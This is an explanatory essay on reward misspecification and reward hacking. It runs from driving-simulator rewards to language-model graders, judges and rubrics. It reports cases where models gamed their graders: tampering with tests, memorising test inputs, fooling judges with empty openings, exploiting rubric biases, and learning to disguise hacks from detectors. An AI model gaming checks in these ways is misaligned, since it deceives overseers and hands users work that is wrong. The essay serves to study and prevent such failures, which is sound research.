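For example, the reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator that several of the other papers also used, gives one point per metre of progress and a little for speed. It subtracts 2 points for leaving the lane but only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway scores about 501 points, while a parked car scores 0.

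Knox and colleagues had to assume some route lengths and speeds. One of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, which doesn't require real-world caution. Another was for a motorway task in which the car cannot stop, so the team assumed a score of 0 for never setting out. But the margins are so large that other reasonable assumptions would probably give the same ranking.

The researchers who wrote these rewards may have missed the problem because they relied on trial and error, which all eight teams that described their design process had used. Trial and error catches faults that show up in training, and Knox and colleagues think this explains why they found no cars driving in circles to collect points. But under the CARLA reward, a completed trip scores 1,003, so a car that can drive well still does best by arriving. The flaw matters when the car can't drive safely and should stay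 put, such as in a snowstorm, and a designer who watches ordinary trips may never see that case.

### Eight checks and one calculation

The team drew up eight checks from these cases. A reward that fails any of the first four has a fault, and failing any of the last four is a warning.

| Check | What a designer looks for | Example or finding from driving |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Points for a way of driving rather than for its outcome | 13 of 19 papers shaped their rewards |
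| 2. Preference order | A pair of trips that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 rewards preferred the crash |
| 3. Risk tolerance | A gamble that the reward accepts and people would refuse | All 9 rewards accepted too much risk |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in training that raises the score | A racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome people care about that has no term | Without a term for comfort, harsh braking costs nothing |
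| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms that count the same outcome | Collision and repair penalties both count a dent |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Changes made because they helped the agent learn | All 8 teams that described their process |
| 8. Incomplete description | Details of the task missing from the write-up | 9 of 10 papers |

The third check needs some arithmetic. Take a reward of +1 per kilometre, a trip of 40 km and a penalty of 100 for a crash. A completed trip scores 40 and a parked car scores 0. A crash at 20 km scores $20-100=-80$. The order is right, so this reward passes the second check. But suppose the car completes the trip with probability $p$ and otherwise crashes halfway. The reward is indifferent between driving and staying parked when

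$$40p-80(1-p)=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At that point the car completes two trips for every one that ends in a crash. It covers $40+40+20=100$ km per collision, which agrees with the team's formula:

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}+\frac12\right)\times 40=100.$$

If the car can manage even slightly more than 100 km between crashes, this reward favours driving.

With one point per kilometre, the answer equals the size of the penalty, provided the penalty is above 20. (Below 20, the crash scores higher than the parked car and the reward fails the second check as well.) A designer who wants at least 100,000 km between collisions therefore has to set the penalty at 100,000. However, Knox warns in his lecture about algorithms that clip rewards to a fixed range, which could reduce a penalty of a million to no more than the bonus for arriving.

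Only two of the nine published rewards ranked the crash below the parked car. One scored driving and staying parked equally at about one collision per kilometre, and the other at about one per 110 metres. Knox and colleagues used American crash statistics to estimate collision rates for human drivers, including a rough rate for drunk drivers aged 16 and 17. Even the strictest of the nine rewards scored driving at least as high as staying parked when the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as those drunk drivers.

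One reasonable argument for mild penalties is that the car crashes constantly early in training, and a severe penalty may teach it that the safest policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting with an agent that can already drive, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. With either approach, the final reward still reflects how bad a crash is.

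### How far this carries over

These figures don't measure how often companies that customise language models write the wrong reward function. The most common mistake in Hungry Thirsty may be rarer at these companies. The shop's grader scores each reply once, when it is finished, so the model can't accumulate points as it writes. A capable base model also already succeeds at many tasks some of the time, so its developer has less reason to add points for partial steps. The mistake can return when a developer trains an agent on long tasks and scores it along the way. For example, a coding agent that earns a point for each test it writes can raise its score by continuing to write tests.

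The shop also set its weights by hand. It gave its label check and its judge half the score each without working out what trade-off that implied. The indifference test would help here. Suppose a customer asks whether the warranty covers something the policy doesn't mention, and the model can either answer or refer the question to a colleague. If a correct answer scores 1, and a wrong answer and a referral both score 0, then even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than a referral. If a wrong answer scores −4 instead, answering scores higher on average than referring only when the model is more than 80% likely to be right, because $p-4(1-p)=0$ at $p=0.8$. The shop has to decide how sure the model should be before it answers, and then choose the penalty to match.

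In other ways the language-model developer has the harder job. The right reward for Hungry Thirsty is four numbers, and nobody can describe a good customer email that way. Knox and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they tried to write better reward terms for driving. One obvious term, the share of the route completed, gives a taxi service that drops every passenger halfway the same average score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the others, though the team would much rather use the second. A large language model is also better at finding weaknesses in a grader than a small agent choosing among six actions on a grid.

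So the 53% could be too high or too low for these developers. But training in the subject does not seem to be enough to protect them from mistakes either. Most of the participants failed on a task with a one-line answer, and published researchers missed a fault that a few sums would have revealed.

### Graders for language models

Nobody appears to have repeated Booth and colleagues' experiment with language models by giving many developers the same task and counting how many of their graders missed its purpose. The shop's case would suit such a study well. The researchers would give each participant the refund policy and an hour to write a grader, then test the grader on replies whose ranking the shop's staff had already agreed on.

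The closest evidence is a set of interviews that Barber and Denain conducted for the research institute Epoch AI with 18 people at AI developers and at start-ups that build training tasks for them. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important mark of quality. A founder of one start-up said that checking for it takes "many many iterations", and a grader rarely holds up on the first attempt. The interviews give no error rate, and some interviewees sell graders, so they have an interest in stressing how hard graders are to make.

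*Gaia2* (2026), which describes a test for language-model agents, reports one failed first attempt at a reward function. The developers used their own grader as a reward in training, and the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its output until the judge model passed wrong answers. They added a check on the style of the output, which stopped this in later runs. The developers fixed the problem quickly because they were specialists and were watching for trouble.

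*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured graders rather than the people who write them. In programming tasks, the grader is usually a set of tests, and the model earns the reward if its code change passes. Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a well-known collection of programming problems, and had an AI model search for changes that passed the tests but behaved differently from the official solution. Claude Sonnet 4 found one for 22% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 58% on average. A developer who checks a grader against an older model therefore learns little about how well it will hold up against a newer one.

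These searches show what a grader would accept if a model searched for it. Rajan examined what graders had accepted in practice, using 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding model. All had passed their tests, and all were worded differently from the official fix. About 19% also behaved differently from the official fix on a case that the task described. Many of those differences were harmless, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. The same method gave 5.4% for a second dataset. No human reviewed these verdicts, and neither sample was random.

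Rajan counts wrong solutions among those that earned a reward, while Booth and colleagues count people whose reward function fails in at least one layout. A figure near 6% therefore does not mean that the people who wrote these graders are far better than the participants in Hungry Thirsty. A grader that is wrong in one case in fifteen can still push training mostly in the right direction, though the next section explains why that may not last.

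Tests can also reject correct work. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit that found this problem in at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks, but Rajan's attacks still succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired version. Graders for scientific tasks resisted attacks much better, and all 61 attempts on one collection failed.

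When a judge model does the scoring, someone has to write its criteria, and people tend to change their criteria once they read the outputs being scored. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes a study in which participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output and reinterpreted old criteria as they graded more. One participant wanted the brand name Nike picked out of a text but not the hashtag that came with it, a distinction few people would think to write down beforehand. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when it teaches the designer what the task is, so they would approve of this kind of revision.

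Domain experts in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also changed their criteria after seeing outputs. The researchers could not tell whether the experts had understood the task better or had only fitted their criteria to the examples they saw, which is the problem Booth and colleagues describe. Testing the criteria on new examples would help to tell which had happened.

Some developers can barely revise their criteria. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that asked experts to improve the criteria a judge model used to score the team's chatbot. The experts disagreed with some of the judge's rankings, but they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores, so they made minor edits and left the structure of the criteria as it was.

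## Why does a small error in the reward grow during training?

Developers usually measure a grader's error rate on replies that the current model writes, but training then changes which replies the model writes. Suppose the appliance shop's starting model answers 99% of emails about late refunds honestly and makes the false promise in the other 1%. The grader scores the false promise 0.15 higher than the honest reply and makes no other mistake, so on the starting model's output it goes wrong once in a hundred replies. The formula for the optimum in the first section gives the share of false promises after training:

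| Weight of the KL penalty (β) | Increase in the odds of a false promise | Share of false promises |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | none | 1% |
| 0.1 | 4.5 times | 4% |
| 0.03 | 148 times | 60% |
| 0.01 | 3.3 million times | almost 100% |

The grader is the same in every row, but its error rate rises because training moves the model towards the replies that the grader misjudges. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) makes the general point that a reward model that predicts preferences well on the original outputs may not do so on the outputs that training produces.

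Not every error does this much damage. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out what happens when a score is the true quality plus random noise. If the two are independent and both follow a bell curve, a reply that scores $s$ points above average has an expected true quality of

$$s\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

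above average. If the noise has a third of the variance of the quality, a reply that scores 4 points above average is really about 3 points above. The developer gets less improvement than the scores promise, but a higher score still means a better reply. True quality falls only if the errors are of a worse kind, either extremely large or concentrated in bad replies, as they are at the shop.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

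In this literature a policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions (it has nothing to do with the shop's refund policy). The reward in training is a proxy for a true reward, which expresses the intended objective as a number. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could lower the true reward. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

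$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi').$$

Here $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ are the average total rewards that policy $\pi$ earns under the two functions, with later rewards discounted. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. This proxy gives equal scores to some choices that the owner would rank, but it never reverses the owner's ranking.

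This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 true point and 0 proxy points. Tossing a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, and doing nothing else, earns half a point on each measure on average, so it scores higher than cleaning the kitchen on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

The theorem generalises this to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current step. It applies when the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy along with every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities. Any two rewards that are unhackable on such a set must rank all of its policies identically, unless at least one of the rewards scores them all equally. The set of all stochastic policies whose choices depend only on the current state meets this condition.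 So does the set of policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score, so the theorem still applies if we consider only well-trained agents.

A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so each reward function behaves like an even slope over the space of those frequencies. If two reward functions slope in even slightly different directions, some small change in the frequencies raises the average reward under one and lowers it under the other.

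Useful unhackable proxies can exist when the set of policies is finite. The original theorem about finite sets was slightly too broad, because it fails when there are only two policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects it by requiring that the policies' action frequencies do not all lie on one line.

These results show that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will move from the better one to the worse. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, earning a low proxy score and a high true one, and that possibility alone makes the two reward functions hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and argues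 for a threshold of true reward below which hacking has occurred. The theorem also may not apply to a particular language model, because it assumes an open set of policies, and the policies that a network of fixed size can represent may not contain one. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how far a given proxy can be optimised before the true reward falls.

### Capability thresholds

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran such experiments in four simulated environments: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine proxies with three kinds of fault and trained networks on them, with the largest network between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest.

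| Fault | Example | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right terms, wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wrong measure of the goal | Average speed in place of average journey time | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Right measure, too narrow an area | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |

The clearest case is the proxy that rewarded average speed instead of short journey times. The network drove some of the cars joining a motorway from a slip road. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, the networks learned to stop their cars on the slip road. The cars on the motorway, which were more numerous, then never had to brake, so average speed rose, but the stopped cars' journeys became extremely long.

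A developer who tested this reward on a small network would have seen good results up to the threshold. Checking ordinary behaviour would also have missed most of the faulty proxies, because proxy and true reward were positively correlated in nearly every case that Pan and colleagues examined, including several where training went wrong.

Two of the five failures depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network kept both hospital use and restrictions low by acting early. It scored worse because Pan and colleagues' true reward includes the political damage from restrictions imposed before people see a crisis. In the insulin simulation, the larger network lowered the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, which counted as a failure because the true reward was based on the patient's expected bill. The traffic failures are harder to dispute. All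 these networks learned from scratch, so a larger one was only a more capable optimiser, whereas a larger language model also starts with more information about what people want.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the effect on language models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its replies.

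They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes $n$ replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without changing any weights. The other method was reinforcement learning. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

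Here $\alpha$ describes how fast the true score rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each method, and they caution that the second formula probably fails very close to $d=0$.

Take best-of-n with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. The true score is $d-0.2d^2$, which peaks where $1-0.4d=0$, at $d=2.5$, with a value of 1.25. At $d=5$ it is back to zero, so all the optimisation has gained nothing. For best-of-n the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which converts these distances into numbers of replies:

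| Replies sampled ($n$) | $d$ | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| about 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, best-of-n sampling would not ruin a model in practice, because the decline past the peak is slow and each further step takes vastly more replies. (Gao and colleagues chose their formula using data from up to 1,000 replies, then tested it on up to 60,000, and it held.) Reinforcement learning has no such limit, since each update starts from the model produced by the last. It also moves the model much further in KL divergence for the same gain, so a safe distance for one method is a poor guide to a safe distance for the other.

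The initial rise isn't guaranteed. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems, using other language models as judges and no KL penalty. The judges saw each solution but not the correct answer. With a 3-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the smaller model's accuracy on new problems fell from 33% to 25%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell to 2% and the share accepted reached 100%. Average accuracy did not rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings of model and judge.

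Wang also ran the same training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger model then improved by about 5 points, so the judges were the reason it had not improved before. The smaller model did not detectably improve even with correct answers, so its flat results under the better judges are weaker evidence that those judges held it back. This caveat does not apply to its collapse under the worst judge.

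### What a KL penalty buys

Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. The true score depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point. The penalty made the model stop moving sooner, but it did not raise the true score at a given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A developer still has to decide how far to let the model move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, link that distance to the amount of data behind the reward model. In their simplified model, the gain in true reward can be at most

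$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons in the training data, $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this ceiling and the risk of overoptimisation grows. The permitted distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, which is slow. If the best achievable gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%.

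Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies. The square-root form fitted the peak gains closely, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled replies, so the rule still needs to be tested with reinforcement learning that updates the model.

The penalty can also fail completely. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Suppose an error above $t$ has probability $1/t^3$ under the starting model, and a new policy raises that probability to $1/t$. The average reward goes up by about 1 or more, since an event worth at least $t$ now happens once in $t$ replies. The KL cost is roughly

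$$\frac{1}{t}\log\frac{1/t}{1/t^3}=\frac{2\log t}{t}.$$

The penalty is about 0.09 at $t=100$ and about 0.002 at $t=10{,}000$. The policy can therefore get the same extra reward for almost no penalty by choosing rarer and larger errors, without having to improve its true quality. With a light tail, where the probability of an error above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the penalty is about 0.95 at $t=100$ and never becomes small.

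Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite result for errors that are light-tailed and independent of true quality: as the developer relaxes the penalty, true quality under the best policy grows without limit, provided quality has no upper bound. In the two open reward models they examined, rewards looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found nothing that a policy could exploit without incurring a large penalty, though it covered only a tiny fraction of possible strings.

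The shop's grader gives scores between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails or cause the failure that heavy tails produce. But its errors depend on quality, since the reply it overrates is a bad one. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the same dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall. Limiting the score also causes problems in some tasks. If a trading program's rewards and penalties are capped, a large loss and a ruinous one can receive the same penalty, so training doesn't teach the program to distinguish them.

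### Do stronger base models hack more?

A stronger model finds more faults in a grader, as the newer Claude model did in Rajan's attacks on programming tests, but it can also do more of the work honestly, so it has less need to exploit them.

Gao and colleagues trained language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same reward model. The larger one gained less from training because it started better, but both peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Wang's results for two model sizes were also inconclusive.

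In some newer tests, stronger models hack less. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for each feature, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger models did better on the hidden tests, but none did as well on them as on the visible ones. *SpecBench* measures agents as they search for a solution, not during training, and some of the gap may be ordinary failure to make the parts of a program work together. At least one agent more clearly intended to game the tests, since its 2,900-line "compiler" was a table of memorised test inputs. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied training in models that handle images as well as text. Hacking fell as models grew to 32 billion parameters, but the rate was still 11.9% with the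 best combination of model, data and reward.

Other results show no such improvement. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) put language models into small grid worlds designed to test safety, and the failures persisted as the models were scaled up to 14 billion parameters. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) rewarded models with a deliberately hackable score. The models that reasoned before answering exploited it sooner than those that didn't, and both kinds ended near the maximum score.

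These findings may differ because honest work can earn full marks in some tasks but not in others. A correct program passes all of SpecBench's visible tests, so a stronger programmer has little to gain by cheating. On the motorway, the stopped cars scored higher than any honest merge, so greater skill led the networks to the bad behaviour. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a similar contrast within one family of models, OpenAI's o3-mini. Under a grader that checked only whether tests passed, attempts to tamper with the tests rose to nearly 80%, while a grader that penalised tampering produced a model that didn't cheat. This explanation is an inference from a handful of dissimilar experiments, and model size is not the only factor. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), only two of eight models learned to exploit a flawed reward during reinforcement training, one with 3 billion parameters and the other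 with 7 billion.

### Stopping early and watching

A developer could fairly object that real training runs are short and that people watch them. In the worked example, sampling 100 replies gave 94% of the best possible true score, so stopping much too early loses little of that score. Skalse and colleagues, whose theorem is the most pessimistic result here, accept that developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care.

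But the training score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after true quality starts to fall. The shop's staff would need to read replies. If 4% of replies contained a false promise, as with $\beta=0.1$ above, staff who read a sample of 50 would miss the problem about one time in eight.

The timing is also hard to predict from experience. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes and noted when at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more often before training did not always reach that point sooner, and repeated runs with identical settings reached it at different times. Sampling more attempts per problem and ordering the problems from easy to hard each made models reach it sooner.

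Deng and colleagues built a simulator that learns from a few small training runs. It predicted the typical onset of hacking in a larger model with an error of about 11%, compared with 24% for an estimate from five real runs of the same recipe. They then used it to choose an order of training problems that roughly doubled the time before hacking took over. The method needs a detector that already recognises the hack, which is easier to build for a known loophole in a test than for an over-generous email. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies without knowing the hack in advance, by comparing each policy with a trusted one. Every detector they tried did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

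Deng and colleagues warn that adding the detector to the reward, so that training removes whatever it catches, can teach a model to disguise its hacks. The developer then gets a better score but a less useful detector.

Early stopping also depends on the reward helping at first. In four of Wang's 12 pairings, average accuracy was below its starting value at every check, the first after only five updates, so not training at all would have been better than stopping early.

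## Do learned judges and machine-written rewards do better?

Instead of writing a scoring rule by hand, a developer can collect comparisons between replies and fit a reward model to them, or give a language model a list of criteria and have it score the replies. A developer who trains robots can also ask a language model to write the reward code. More than half of the participants in Booth and colleagues' study failed at choosing reward values. Each of these methods spares the developer that task but introduces errors from other sources.

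### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Someone who can't decide whether a reply deserves 0.7 or 0.8 can often tell which of two replies is better. To build a reward model, the shop would collect pairs of replies to the same email, ask its staff to mark the better one, and train a network to give each reply a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

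$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $r$ is the network's score, and $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ for prompt $x$. Suppose the network gives the honest reply A a score of 2.0 and the false promise B a score of 0.5. The predicted probability that staff prefer A is $1/(1+e^{-1.5})$, or about 0.82.

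Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the choice people made. If the staff chose A, the loss is 0.20 and the update barely changes the scores. If they chose B, the loss is 1.70 and the update raises B's score and lowers A's by much more. A single score, such as 2.0, has no meaning on its own because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores.

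The fitted model reproduces whatever the raters prefer. Suppose the raters see only the emails, and 60% of them pick B, the warm reply with the false promise. The best-fitting scores then put B above A by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, about 0.41, compared with only 0.15 under the shop's handmade grader. The raters make the same mistake as the old judge because they can't check the stock either.

### What a benchmark score predicts

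*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations. On most of the test, the model must score the one correct reply above three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25%. The table compares the best reward model tested, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro acting as a judge.

| Skill | Skywork reward model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge |
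|---|---|---|
| Spotting factual errors | 84.6 | 75.5 |
| Checking precise instructions | 66.3 | 61.9 |
| Maths | 77.6 | 89.8 |
| Safety | 96.7 | 88.1 |
| Spotting off-topic answers | 98.4 | 80.5 |
| Treating equally good answers alike | 81.2 | 81.1 |
| Average | 84.1 | 79.5 |

These figures are from mid-2025, and newer models may do better. The weakest skill covers instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", which a few lines of code can check perfectly, so a developer has no reason to leave that part of the score to a model. (A later section covers reward models that misjudge safety after fine-tuning.)

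A high score on the benchmark usually leads to a better product when the developer uses the reward model for best-of-n sampling. When Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the picks.

A reward model's benchmark score is only weakly linked to how well it works in reinforcement learning. Researchers trained one language model with 17 different reward models, using PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The language model started with an average of 54.1 across nine tests. Suitable reward models raised that to about 60, whether they had scored 50 or 68 on the benchmark. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different base model than the language model did, or had learned from different kinds of prompts. In those cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models often failed to help.

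*RewardBench 2* therefore advises developers to copy the training recipe of the top-scoring reward model rather than download the model itself. A developer who starts from someone else's base model would have to train a matching reward model, which removes much of the convenience of using an existing one. The first RewardBench was an even poorer guide, since *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on it were associated with worse results after training.

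### Judges that reward empty answers

A judge model needs no preference data, only a prompt. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a serious fault in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. Their judge, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with a correct reference answer and returned yes or no. During training, the answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model being trained was writing only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge kept marking correct.

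The team then tried ten empty answers, some of them a single punctuation mark or a blank space, on a range of judges. On questions from many subjects, LLaMA3-70B accepted them 66% of the time on average and Qwen2.5-72B 51%. The rate was 10% for GPT-4o, 0.9% for OpenAI's o1 and 0.7% for Claude 4. A judge with a low average can still be exploited, since Claude 4 accepted "Let's solve this problem step by step" 4.1% of the time. These judges are all from 2025 or earlier, so the best current ones are probably harder to fool in this way. Developers who choose a cheap judge may still have the problem.

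Asking the judge to reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help, but retraining the judge did. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written solutions, cut each to its first sentence, labelled the results as incorrect and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. Judges trained on this mixture accepted almost no empty answers, including kinds not seen in training, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders. This method works for a fault the developer already knows about.

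Judges also have faults that affect sensible answers. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises research showing that a judge's choice between two answers can depend on their order, that judges favour their own writing, and that a judge can be highly consistent while agreeing poorly with people. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), leading models repeated comparisons that clinical specialists had already made. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI was best but ranked the others differently. GPT-5.5 favoured itself so strongly that its ratings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.2).

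The order of replies doesn't matter in the shop's training, because the judge scores each reply alone. Self-preference should matter less there too, since one model writes all the replies. But if the shop used the same judge to choose between two base models, self-preference could mislead it.

### Marking against a rubric

For tasks without a checkable answer, developers now commonly use a rubric, a list of criteria with a weight for each. The judge decides whether the reply meets each criterion, and ordinary code adds up the result. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the score as

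$$R=\frac{\sum_{w_k>0}w_k\,g_k+\sum_{w_k<0}|w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k|w_k|}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. Undesirable properties have negative weights, so a reply earns those points by avoiding them. The shop's rubric for the kettle email might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
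| Offers a free replacement | 3 | yes | yes |
| Explains that the refund period is over | 2 | yes | no |
| Says how to return the kettle | 1 | yes | no |
| Promises something untrue | −4 | no | yes |
| **Score** | | **1.0** | **0.3** |

This is a clear improvement on asking how satisfied the customer would be, since the honest reply now scores much higher. But a reply that meets the first three criteria and adds a false promise of a voucher scores 0.6 only if the judge recognises the promise as false. If the judge misses it, or if the shop never thought of the last criterion, the reply scores 1.0 and ties with A.

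Language-model judges make quite a lot of mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models gave the right verdict on 76% to 79% of criteria in the RiceChem collection. Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI compared judges with a panel of three leading models. The cheap GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

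They then used each judge to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a base model that can already follow instructions. Every 25 updates, they took the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit and calculated the share that the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without rising. On HealthBench, a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

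Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. They accepted answers that met only part of a compound requirement, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted answers that covered the right topic without making the specific claim. The largest group of errors came from criteria that combined two requirements, so a developer could probably avoid some of them by splitting such criteria.

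### Correct marks on an incomplete rubric

A stronger judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge against those from the base model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by about 1 point but lowered conciseness by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9.

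About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and less than 9% to errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can easily list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way it might mislead. The trained model earned its extra points by writing longer answers with more claims, including more wrong ones.

No clinician rated these answers, and the team ran each training setup only once. They also didn't test whether rebalancing the weights would fix the problem. But judge models usually score longer answers higher, and that bias would have worked against this result.

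Because a real judge has many biases at once, researchers can rarely tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore introduced one known bias at a time. They added 0.5 to the score whenever a reply had a particular feature, such as self-praise, and trained the small model Qwen3-4B on the total. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It tended to do so sooner when the feature had correlated with good answers early in training. A model may therefore be quickest to exploit a bias that looks harmless because it rewards a feature common in good answers.

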